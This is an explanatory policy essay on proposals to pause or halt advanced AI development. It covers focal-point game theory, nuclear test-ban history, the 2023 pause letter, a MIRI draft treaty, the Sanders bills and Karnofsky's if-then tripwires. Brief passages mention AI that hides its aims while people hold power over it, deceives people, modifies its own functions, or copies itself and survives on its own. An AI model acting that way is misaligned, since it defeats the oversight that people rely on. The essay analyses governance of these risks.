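# Pauses, moratoria and if-then commitments as coordination points on AI development

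## Focal points and the argument for a clean stopping line

Since 2023, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have proposed several plans to stop or slow its development. Some want work on the most powerful systems to end at once. Others would let it continue up to a fixed level of capability, or until tests reveal a particular danger. Most of these plans depend on rivals acting together, because a company or country that stops alone falls behind and may not make anyone safer. One argument for a complete stop is that rivals should find it easier to agree on than a partial limit, because they would not have to negotiate where to set the limit.

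People in this debate use several terms loosely, so this section defines them. An unconditional stop is a halt that applies now, whatever tests of AI systems show. A pause is a halt that its backers expect to end on a date or when a condition is met; the open letter of March 2023 asked for one. A moratorium is a halt that governments impose as a rule or that the parties agree on, with or without an end date. An if-then commitment, the form that the writer Holden Karnofsky has championed, is a promise that if an AI system gains a specified capability, work will wait until specified protections are in place. Pacing, the aim of several proposals from 2026, means slowing improvement in AI capabilities without halting development. A free variable is any detail that a proposal leaves people to argue over, such as a number, a date or a test.

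### "No gas" and "some gas"

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose without agreeing on it beforehand, because each expects the others to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition). A couple who lose each other in a department store will find each other if both see a sign telling separated customers to meet at the information booth. They don't have to like the booth, as long as each expects the other to go there.

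Parties who can talk to each other still need such a signal. Schelling argued that in most bargains there is a range of outcomes that each side would accept rather than walk away, and each side knows this about the other. Whatever position one side takes, the other therefore has reason to push further, unless something marks that position as a place to stop. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there because there is no other obvious place to stop, but one who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding.

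Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which the two sides in the Second World War refrained from using under what he took to be a largely tacit agreement. Neither side had to guess what "no gas" meant, whereas a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Armies might have permitted gas only against soldiers, only for defenders, or only after a warning, and some of those rules might have been fairer to both sides. But neither side could have guessed which rule the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

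Schelling, though, applied this conclusion to agreements that people reach tacitly or through partial, haphazard negotiation. Those need terms that differ in kind and "cannot simply be a matter of degree". Where people can speak freely, other focal points may appear, and several of Schelling's own examples are numbers. A car salesman who asks $2,507.63 is practically inviting the buyer to round down to $2,500. The countries that funded a postwar relief agency argued over many formulas and settled on 1 per cent of national product. So the claim that "none" beats every number goes further than Schelling did. He also described a tactic for a party that dislikes the obvious outcome, which is to multiply the definitions of every term until that outcome no longer stands out. This is easy to do when a proposal has many free variables.

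### Two companies

Whether an obvious stopping line helps depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to stop or race without seeing the other's choice. The numbers measure how well a company does overall, including its share of any harm.

| Payoff to a company | The other stops | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

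Let *p* be the probability that one company assigns to the other stopping. On average, the company gets 4*p* from stopping and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Stopping is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is above two-thirds. A company that thinks its rival is as likely to race as to stop expects 2 from stopping and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though both companies would prefer that both stop and get 4 each.

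This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other also shows it. A focal point helps by raising *p*. Suppose each company is 90 per cent sure that the other is willing to stop, but there are three equally sensible places to do it and no hint which the other will choose. If stopping at different places counts as failure, *p* is only 30 per cent, and racing has the higher expected payoff, 2.3 against 1.2. If one of the three places is obvious to both, *p* returns to 90 per cent and stopping has the higher expected payoff, 3.6 against 2.9.

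If the 3 becomes a 5, perhaps because the company that gets there first keeps the market for good, racing brings 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a company certain that its rival will stop gets 5 by racing and 4 by stopping. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma. A focal point doesn't help by itself, because the companies' problem is no longer predicting what the other will do, so someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other has stopped would restore the original game, provided that someone can detect the racing and enforce the penalty.

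### The argument and its AI versions

The case for a clean stopping line rests on four premises:

1. Each side prefers joint restraint to a joint race.
2. Several stopping lines would serve, so the sides must pick one.
3. A line without free variables picks itself out.
4. Everyone can see when somebody crosses it.

A preference for joint restraint is too weak to support the argument. If a company that races alone gets 5, both companies still race, even though both would prefer the 4 each they get from stopping together to the 2 each they get from racing. The argument needs the stronger claim that a company would choose to stop once it was sure its rival had stopped. How far this holds for real AI companies depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is and how much they think the winner would keep.

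The AI versions of the argument also draw on Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), in which he asked why no government had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs, but people still treated everything nuclear, whatever its size, as different in kind. They did so partly out of instinct and partly because they saw no natural stopping place once anyone had used a small nuclear weapon. Schelling thought such lines could be destroyed. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wanted to remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and Schelling warned that officials like him might look for minor occasions to wear it down.

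In 2022, a forum writer applied this lecture to AI. The writer argued that advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in being so expensive that few can build it, and that those few answer to voters, shareholders or regulators. But AI lacks a clear line based on something an outsider can ask about a model, as one can ask whether a weapon is nuclear. The writer tentatively suggested size, since a person with no expertise and no access to the model can still ask how big it is and, if the answer is honest, learn something about the danger. But size is a matter of degree, so people would have to haggle over the limit, which they can avoid when the line is whether a weapon is nuclear. Governments after 1945 could also keep to the nuclear line by carrying on as they were, whereas any halt to AI would require a change of course.

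Another forum writer, in 2024, centred the argument on free variables. A policy that must spread among many people shrinks to a handful of words, and everyone who passes it on bends it towards their own interests. A simple policy survives because listeners can recognise and repair a garbled copy. By this standard "shut it all down" is a focal point, but a promise to do so on evidence of deceptive, power-seeking models is not, because interested parties can shape what counts as evidence. A limit of 10²⁵ operations on training compute (the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, a common proxy for its power) also fails, because nothing about that number makes it a more natural limit than one ten times higher or lower. The writer allowed that a number could become focal once people had grown used to it.

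The same writer also identified accelerating AI, beating China and giving a single organisation a monopoly on the research as focal policies, and expected the monopoly to attract more support than a shutdown. So the absence of free variables rules out some policies but doesn't single one out, and racing ahead is about as simple a rule as stopping. The shutdown slogan also has a free variable, since any written agreement would have to say which systems "it" covers.

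### Two experiments

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested whether people still coordinate on an obvious option when their interests diverge slightly. In one game, described in the paper's *Web Appendix*, two anonymous classmates each chose X or Y and won money only if they chose the same letter. X is the obvious choice, if only because it comes first. When either letter paid both players $5, their choices implied a match in 64 per cent of possible pairings. The experimenters then made X worth more to one player and Y worth more to the other. With payoffs of $5 and $5.10, the match rate fell to 38 per cent, which is worse than tossing coins. It was 46 per cent with $5 and $6, and 47 per cent with $5 and $10.

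In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, which also gives the rates above, Van Elten and Penczynski (2019) repeated the game with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. Their rates were 93 per cent for equal payoffs and 49 or 50 per cent for unequal ones. Each student also wrote to a teammate to justify the choice, which gave some insight into their reasoning. With equal payoffs, nearly everyone chose X. With unequal payoffs, most of the strategic players first assumed that the other side would choose its own larger prize, then tried to outguess it. One student reasoned that anybody would give in over four cents and that the other team would think so too, and therefore took the bigger share. Offering larger prizes does not seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination when payoffs were equal but made no difference when they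 were unequal.

AI companies rarely face equal payoffs. A freeze today would preserve the leading company's advantage, while a somewhat higher cap would let a laggard catch up before both had to stop, so they would prefer different lines. Still, the students in the experiments were strangers who played for small sums and could not talk to the other side. Negotiators can talk, offer compensation and try again next year. The experiments are therefore better evidence against relying only on a line's obviousness than against the possibility of agreement.

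Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked at a different weakness, uncertainty about where the danger lies. They put 500 students into groups of ten, and each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 apiece, and ten expensive ones, at €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and every member lost €15 unless the group's total reached a threshold. The threshold was exactly 150 chips for some groups, while for others a computer drew it at random, after everyone had contributed, from the range 145–155, 140–160, 135–165 or 100–200. Every range was centred on 150, and in every version the group as a whole did best by contributing enough to be certain of avoiding the loss.

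In theory, cooperation breaks down once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Contributing an expensive chip costs a player €0.95, net of the €0.05 that comes back. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip within it cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, so a player will contribute if the others are doing their part. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth only €0.75, so the player does better to leave it to others.

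The students behaved much as the theory predicts. With a known threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. With the range 145–155, four groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With the ranges 140–160 and 135–165, every group failed. With the widest range, only one group lowered its risk, by 7 per cent. The students had made non-binding pledges beforehand, and the share who gave at least what they had pledged fell from 98 per cent with a known threshold to 18 per cent with the widest range.

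For the two companies, uncertainty about the threshold turns the 3 into a 5. Nobody can locate the level at which AI becomes catastrophic nearly as precisely as those students needed to, so fear of that level is unlikely to hold companies back by itself. A line that does not depend on locating the danger may not hold them back either. The students had a safe rule of that sort, which was to contribute up to the top of the range, and they did not keep to it. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that such cases call for enforcement, and pointed to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

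### The nuclear test bans

Governments have tried both clean lines and partial ones on nuclear testing, with mixed results. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, and in August President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt if Moscow and London joined. All three powers rushed through some last tests and then stopped, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The rule was as clean as "no gas". It held until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviets carried out 31 tests in about three months, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the United States resumed underground testing within weeks of the Soviet restart.

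Meanwhile the three governments had been trying to make the halt permanent. A total ban left no threshold to negotiate, but the talks stalled over how many inspections were needed to verify it. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. Their standard figure was 20 inspections a year. The Kennedy administration later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy himself would consider 6 or even 5. Khrushchev would go no higher than 3.

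In 1963, negotiators dropped underground tests from a proposed nuclear test ban because they could not agree how to verify compliance. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The ban is partial, but its line still marks a difference in kind, and a breach would be hard to hide. Experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 had judged that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton. Negotiators settled the text in July 1963, within weeks of turning to the narrower ban. But underground testing became routine, and France and China continued testing in the atmosphere.

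The 1974 limit on underground weapons tests is harder to square with the argument for clean lines, because it was a bare number. American and Soviet negotiators wrote a treaty capping the size of the tests and left the figure blank in the printed text. Timerbaev, who sat on the Soviet side, recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet agencies had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton, a few at 500 kilotons and so on down. The diplomats thought this would need more monitoring than Moscow would accept. By a second-hand account that Timerbaev considered fairly reliable, the American military wanted 600 kilotons and the two foreign ministers agreed on 200. Nixon then asked for 150 at the summit, and Brezhnev agreed after conferring with colleagues. It helped that both countries had largely finished developing their biggest warheads.

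The two countries haggled afterwards over whether anyone had crossed the line. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Ifft, a member of the American delegation, describes how they agreed in 1976 to observe the limit before ratifying it, and how charges of Soviet cheating soon followed. Scientists could not refute the charges, because the same seismic data could support an estimate above or below 150 kilotons. The negotiators had foreseen some of this and had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had measured explosions at each other's test sites. Ifft still did not know whether the Soviets had ever gone over the limit. Even so, neither government abandoned the limit during those fourteen years, while the cleaner moratorium of 1958 had lasted less than three.

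Diplomats produced a total ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty* page. The ban requires ratification by a list of named states, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Most testing stopped anyway. Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in 1991, and the United States followed with a moratorium. In 2007 Timerbaev wrote that Russia, the United States, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan were all observing a halt, though no treaty in force obliged them to give up underground tests altogether.

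## Calls for an unconditional stop

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made an AI pause a public issue. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Labs could keep selling their existing systems and training smaller models. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

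This proposal leaves at least five questions open: how to measure a system's power, how far beyond six months the pause should run, who counts as a key actor, how to verify compliance, and how long governments should wait before stepping in.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" caused the most trouble. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute answered critics who said that nobody knew what the phrase meant. It replied that total training compute was a good proxy, so a pause could, for example, apply to runs above some threshold, but it named no figure. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so other labs could not be sure whether their next runs would cross the line. Only OpenAI, the leading company, knew the figure, and a pause would have protected its lead. Publishing the figure would have helped only for a while, because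 training methods improve and a later model can beat GPT-4 with less compute.

The institute believed that the companies wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. In terms of the two-company game, it saw the labs as being in an assurance game. It argued that nobody "wins" by developing AI that may be uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

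No leading lab announced a pause after the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when it made the news, Fortune (2023) reported. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI may not have changed its plans, though. As the blogger Scott Alexander noted in *Pause For Thought* (2023), most people expected the labs to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. Musk signed the letter but went on to lead his own AI company, xAI.

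### "Shut it all down"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, did not sign the letter. He explained why in TIME a week after it was published. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. If the first attempt failed, he wrote, nobody would be left alive to learn from it.

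His halt would cover all large new training runs, in every country, indefinitely, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use to train models, and track every such chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

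Yudkowsky saw the appeal of a rule with no exceptions. He said that if he could write the law freely, he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, provided it never reached the point of talking or planning. But if the exemption complicated matters at all, he would drop it and say "just shut it all down". "No gas" prevailed over fairer rules about poison gas because it, too, had no exceptions.

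Yudkowsky's proposal still depends on a numerical limit. He asked for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, and wanted governments to lower it over the years as algorithms became more efficient. Somebody would have to choose the ceiling, how fast it falls, and how many chips make a "large" cluster. They would also have to decide what would end the halt, since he named no test.

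The airstrikes would punish a country that would rather race even if everyone else stopped. The threat might work against a small country, but it is hard to believe against China or the United States. Alexander warned that even quieter methods, such as sabotaging a rival's chip industry, could lead great powers into a wider conflict.

PauseAI, a campaign group that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, held street protests and called for a treaty to stop anyone training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group kept the letter's GPT-4 threshold, with all its problems, but replaced the six-month limit with two conditions, neither of which has an agreed test.

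### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

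"No superintelligence" is a better slogan than "nothing more powerful than GPT-4" because it doesn't become dated with each new model and it sounds like a difference in kind. It leaves three obvious questions open: what counts as superintelligence, how much agreement counts as consensus, and how much support counts as buy-in.

But the moratorium proposed in the statement would not have required any lab to stop its current work. It covered only superintelligence, which nobody had built, so a company could keep training larger models and maintain that each one fell short. A country that breaks a ban on using nuclear weapons reveals the breach at once, but the first clear evidence that someone had broken a ban on superintelligence might be the disaster the ban was supposed to prevent.

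Four MIRI researchers tried to close this gap a month later by writing out a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so countries that join would also have to prevent any work that materially advances towards it. Under the full draft text (2025), anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. The limits for new models are numbers:

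| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations. People could keep using current models, but labs could not retrain many of them from scratch. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They chose low limits because they think setting them too high would be much worse than setting them too low.

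Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so it would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to deter most cheats. But it would need only 73 days to reach 10²³ operations, or about five months at half speed, so the draft looks weaker against somebody who secretly improves an existing model.

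Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses, and other advocates of a treaty have proposed different ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one that would reserve all development above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and another that would do so above 10²⁴. The first also has a second threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵. If advocates of a treaty differ by a factor of ten over the same kind of limit, rivals will probably bargain over where to set it.

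Algorithmic progress is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then need no approval. Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the ceiling. The MIRI draft would instead ban research that makes training more efficient, and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Still, finding out what researchers are thinking about is far harder than counting the chips in a building.

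The draft has at least seven free variables, counting the three compute limits, the size of a permitted cluster, the list of approved methods, the scope of the research ban and the conditions for lifting the halt. Although the draft is roughly Yudkowsky's plan in legal form, his article has fewer, because a short demand leaves most of its variables unstated until someone has to write the rules.

The draft treaty's voting rules could limit haggling over its numbers. The United States and China would begin as the only members of its executive council, which could change nothing unless both agreed, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical staff. Once the two governments had agreed on the numbers, each number would stand until both wanted to change it. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests lasted in much the same way, although nobody thought 150 was a natural figure.

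Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and propose working toward an agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This is in tension with the case for a clean line, since a reluctant government can stop at any stage. They reply that arms control has usually advanced this way. They oppose delaying a halt until danger is closer, because nobody can reliably predict when it will arrive, and because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must police its use as well as the training of new ones.

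### Sanders's bills

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has twice brought the idea of a halt to the US Congress. In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. This limit would be the easiest to check of any discussed here because building sites are easy to see, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee on the day he introduced it. By June nothing more had happened, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an unofficial tracker.

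The second bill, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, goes much further. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

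The definition of superintelligence seems to have shifted within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might include models already on sale. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the target as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction. Regulators would have to test for these, so this part of the bill works much like the "if" in an if-then commitment. At least four parts of the bill are therefore unsettled: the definition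 of superintelligence, the precursor characteristics, the meaning of "advanced AI" and the content of the rules that would end the pause.

It also binds only the United States, though it directs the government to seek agreements abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal. Their objection is reasonable if Scher and colleagues are right that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

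Some company leaders at least talk as though they were in an assurance game. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has argued that a pause in 2023 made little sense, said in February 2026 that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Such promises are easy to make while nobody else is stopping. President Trump described a different game when he told the United Nations that September, in remarks Roll Call reported, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes that will race even if he is certain that China would stop. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

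The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, despite endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both bills lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

### The 2023 AI Pause Debate

People who fear AI have made some of the sharpest objections to a halt. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI among forecasters, researchers and activists, all of whom thought AI was dangerous. According to Alexander, they could not agree on what "pause" meant. Many had signed the six-month letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend its proposal. Some participants wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, some wanted to pause until a regulator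 was in place, and some wanted a pause to last as long as it could be enforced. David Manheim, who favoured pausing until there was a regulator, concluded afterwards that many opponents of a pause had argued against something its supporters did not want.

These people had no market share to protect and could talk to one another freely, yet the word "pause" still didn't produce agreement among them. That is strong evidence against "pause" as a focal point. It is weaker evidence against "stop", which Rob Bensinger defended in the debate and which was less open to misunderstanding.

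Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. Safety researchers would have only weak models to experiment on, while some developers would move to countries that had not joined and labs at home would exploit gaps in the definition of a "frontier" model. Chips would also keep improving. Their performance for a given price had doubled about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause. Once the pause ended, AI might advance so suddenly that there would be no time to correct mistakes.

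The last of these objections depends on how the halt ends. Governments could lift it gradually, though Belrose doubted that they would do so in an orderly way. The MIRI draft provides for tracking chips but allows factories to keep making them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that withdrew might therefore build a superintelligence quickly. Manheim responded to the concern about countries that stay outside by pointing to the bans on human cloning and ozone-depleting gases, and argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. Belrose thought that most such treaties fail, and that one strong enough to work would require a degree of global tyranny. Manheim replied that no treaty so far had led to that.

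The value of better models for safety research remained disputed. Belrose took the good behaviour of chatbots as a sign that researchers were learning to control AI. Several others replied that a model with hidden aims would behave just as well while people had power over it.

Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett argued that if an AI might hide its intentions, no developer could prove a new system safe, so a halt "until it is safe" could continue by default. As training became cheaper, enforcing the halt might require a worldwide police state.

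Manheim accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but did not accept that governments would keep a rule everyone agreed had become pointless. Bensinger was less troubled by the idea of a long halt. Alexander thought a treaty was far more likely to go unsigned or fail than to produce a world dictatorship, and expected any halt to end once people could train a powerful AI on a laptop.

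Barnett's list of temporary halts that became permanent includes the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, though that moratorium collapsed before governments signed the 1963 treaty.

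## If-then commitments: stopping only when a named danger appears

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted AI companies to stop only when their models came close to being dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop this idea, gave it a standard form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers an if-then commitment a tripwire capability. Either a company or a regulator could choose it.

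In Karnofsky's main example, a model reaches the tripwire if it could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He imagines an amateur with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, and suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 per cent.

Ideally, testers would give such amateurs the model and some basic equipment, give a control group only textbooks and search engines, and count how many in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers need substitutes. They could set laboratory tasks that use a harmless pathogen but are as hard as the hardest steps in making a weapon. They could have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, to learn where amateurs need help, and turn the transcripts into automated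 questions. The cheapest method, and the most common one in 2024, is to quiz the model on chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy quiz is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the company acts when tests show the tripwire is near.

Once a model enters the buffer, the company may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it. The company may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To meet the first condition, the company could train the model to refuse, monitor what users ask for, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. A "red team" would then try to break these defences, and the company would release the model only if the team failed. A company that cannot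 meet both conditions must not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

In a follow-up paper, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six candidates for the "if". A model would reach a tripwire if it could:

- advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
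- help a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of these kinds;
- make professional persuasion far more effective for each dollar spent;
- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources;
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- automate research on AI itself, or greatly accelerate it.

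He looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, would require difficult protections, and could cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted to pair each one with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model did well on that test, no practical test could rule out the capability, and the company should act as though the model might well have it.

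AI companies had already published policies of this kind. In 2023 Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks by mid-2024. OpenAI made fairly specific commitments to release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with protections in place, and to stop developing any that it still rated above "high". Google DeepMind named its tripwires but would decide case by case which protections each one required.

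### Why people might sign

In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky called the weapons promise a potentially "appealing compromise". People who think the danger is close can sign because they expect the promise to bring protections soon, while those who think the danger is remote or imaginary can sign because they expect the promise to require little more than some tests.

One contributor to the 2023 debate made a similar case for conditional pauses. The contributor argued that most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, and that conditions meet less opposition when they are closer to evident harm. A pause at GPT-4's level would have stopped work that companies were already planning, whereas a conditional pause does not require anyone to stop current work. The contributor's example of a trigger was a model that could do 80 per cent of the subtasks involved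 in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80 per cent reliability. The contributor conceded that an unconditional pause is simpler to explain and harder to game.

A made-up example shows why the promise is attractive and why it may not last. Suppose a halt would cost a company $10 billion, and the company sees a 5 per cent chance that it will ever reach the tripwire. The expected cost of signing is $500 million, while stopping today would cost the full $10 billion. But if tests later suggest that a model has reached the tripwire, the company can save the whole $10 billion by deciding that the tests were inconclusive. The disagreement about danger that the promise let people set aside then returns, with far more money at stake.

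### Ambiguous triggers and late stops

The weapons promise leaves at least six questions open: who counts as an amateur, what chance of success is substantial, how much damage is catastrophic, how wide the buffer should be, how hard the red team must try and how secure the storage must be. In the policies of 2023 and 2024, the company that stood to lose from a halt answered most of these itself. Karnofsky complained that the companies' triggers used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave testers a lot of room for interpretation.

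He answered that the early promises were prototypes. Companies would try out tests and protections, outside auditors would begin to check them, and governments could turn whatever worked into law, perhaps within a few years. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company abandon its promise if a rival that had made none was close to building a more capable model. With that clause, the promise also depends on what the rival does, so the companies again face the assurance game.

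In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) doubts that conditional pauses are always easier to agree on. A company that promises one is promising to act on ambiguous evidence, some of it about what its rivals will do, and Irving notes that companies seldom act on such evidence. This is a good objection to the claim that conditional pauses are easier to keep, but a weaker objection to the claim that they are easier to agree to, since three leading companies adopted such policies and none adopted the six-month pause.

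Another difficulty is that a developer would probably have to stop when it had the most to lose. A model near a dangerous capability is likely to be its developer's most valuable yet, with rivals close behind. But the contributor who favoured conditional pauses expected the evidence of danger to be clearer by then, which would strengthen the will to stop. Safety researchers would also have better models to study.

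Experience with biological weapons gives reason to doubt that the evidence will be clearer. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. A tripwire is supposed to replace an unknown threshold with a known one. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, companies are in much the same position as the students who had to guess how many chips would avert a loss.

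Another participant in the debate pointed out that governments can take years to begin arms control talks, and several more to finish them. A treaty they start to negotiate when the danger appears will come too late. They could instead sign a conditional treaty in advance, but then they would have to negotiate the tripwires while still disagreeing about the danger.

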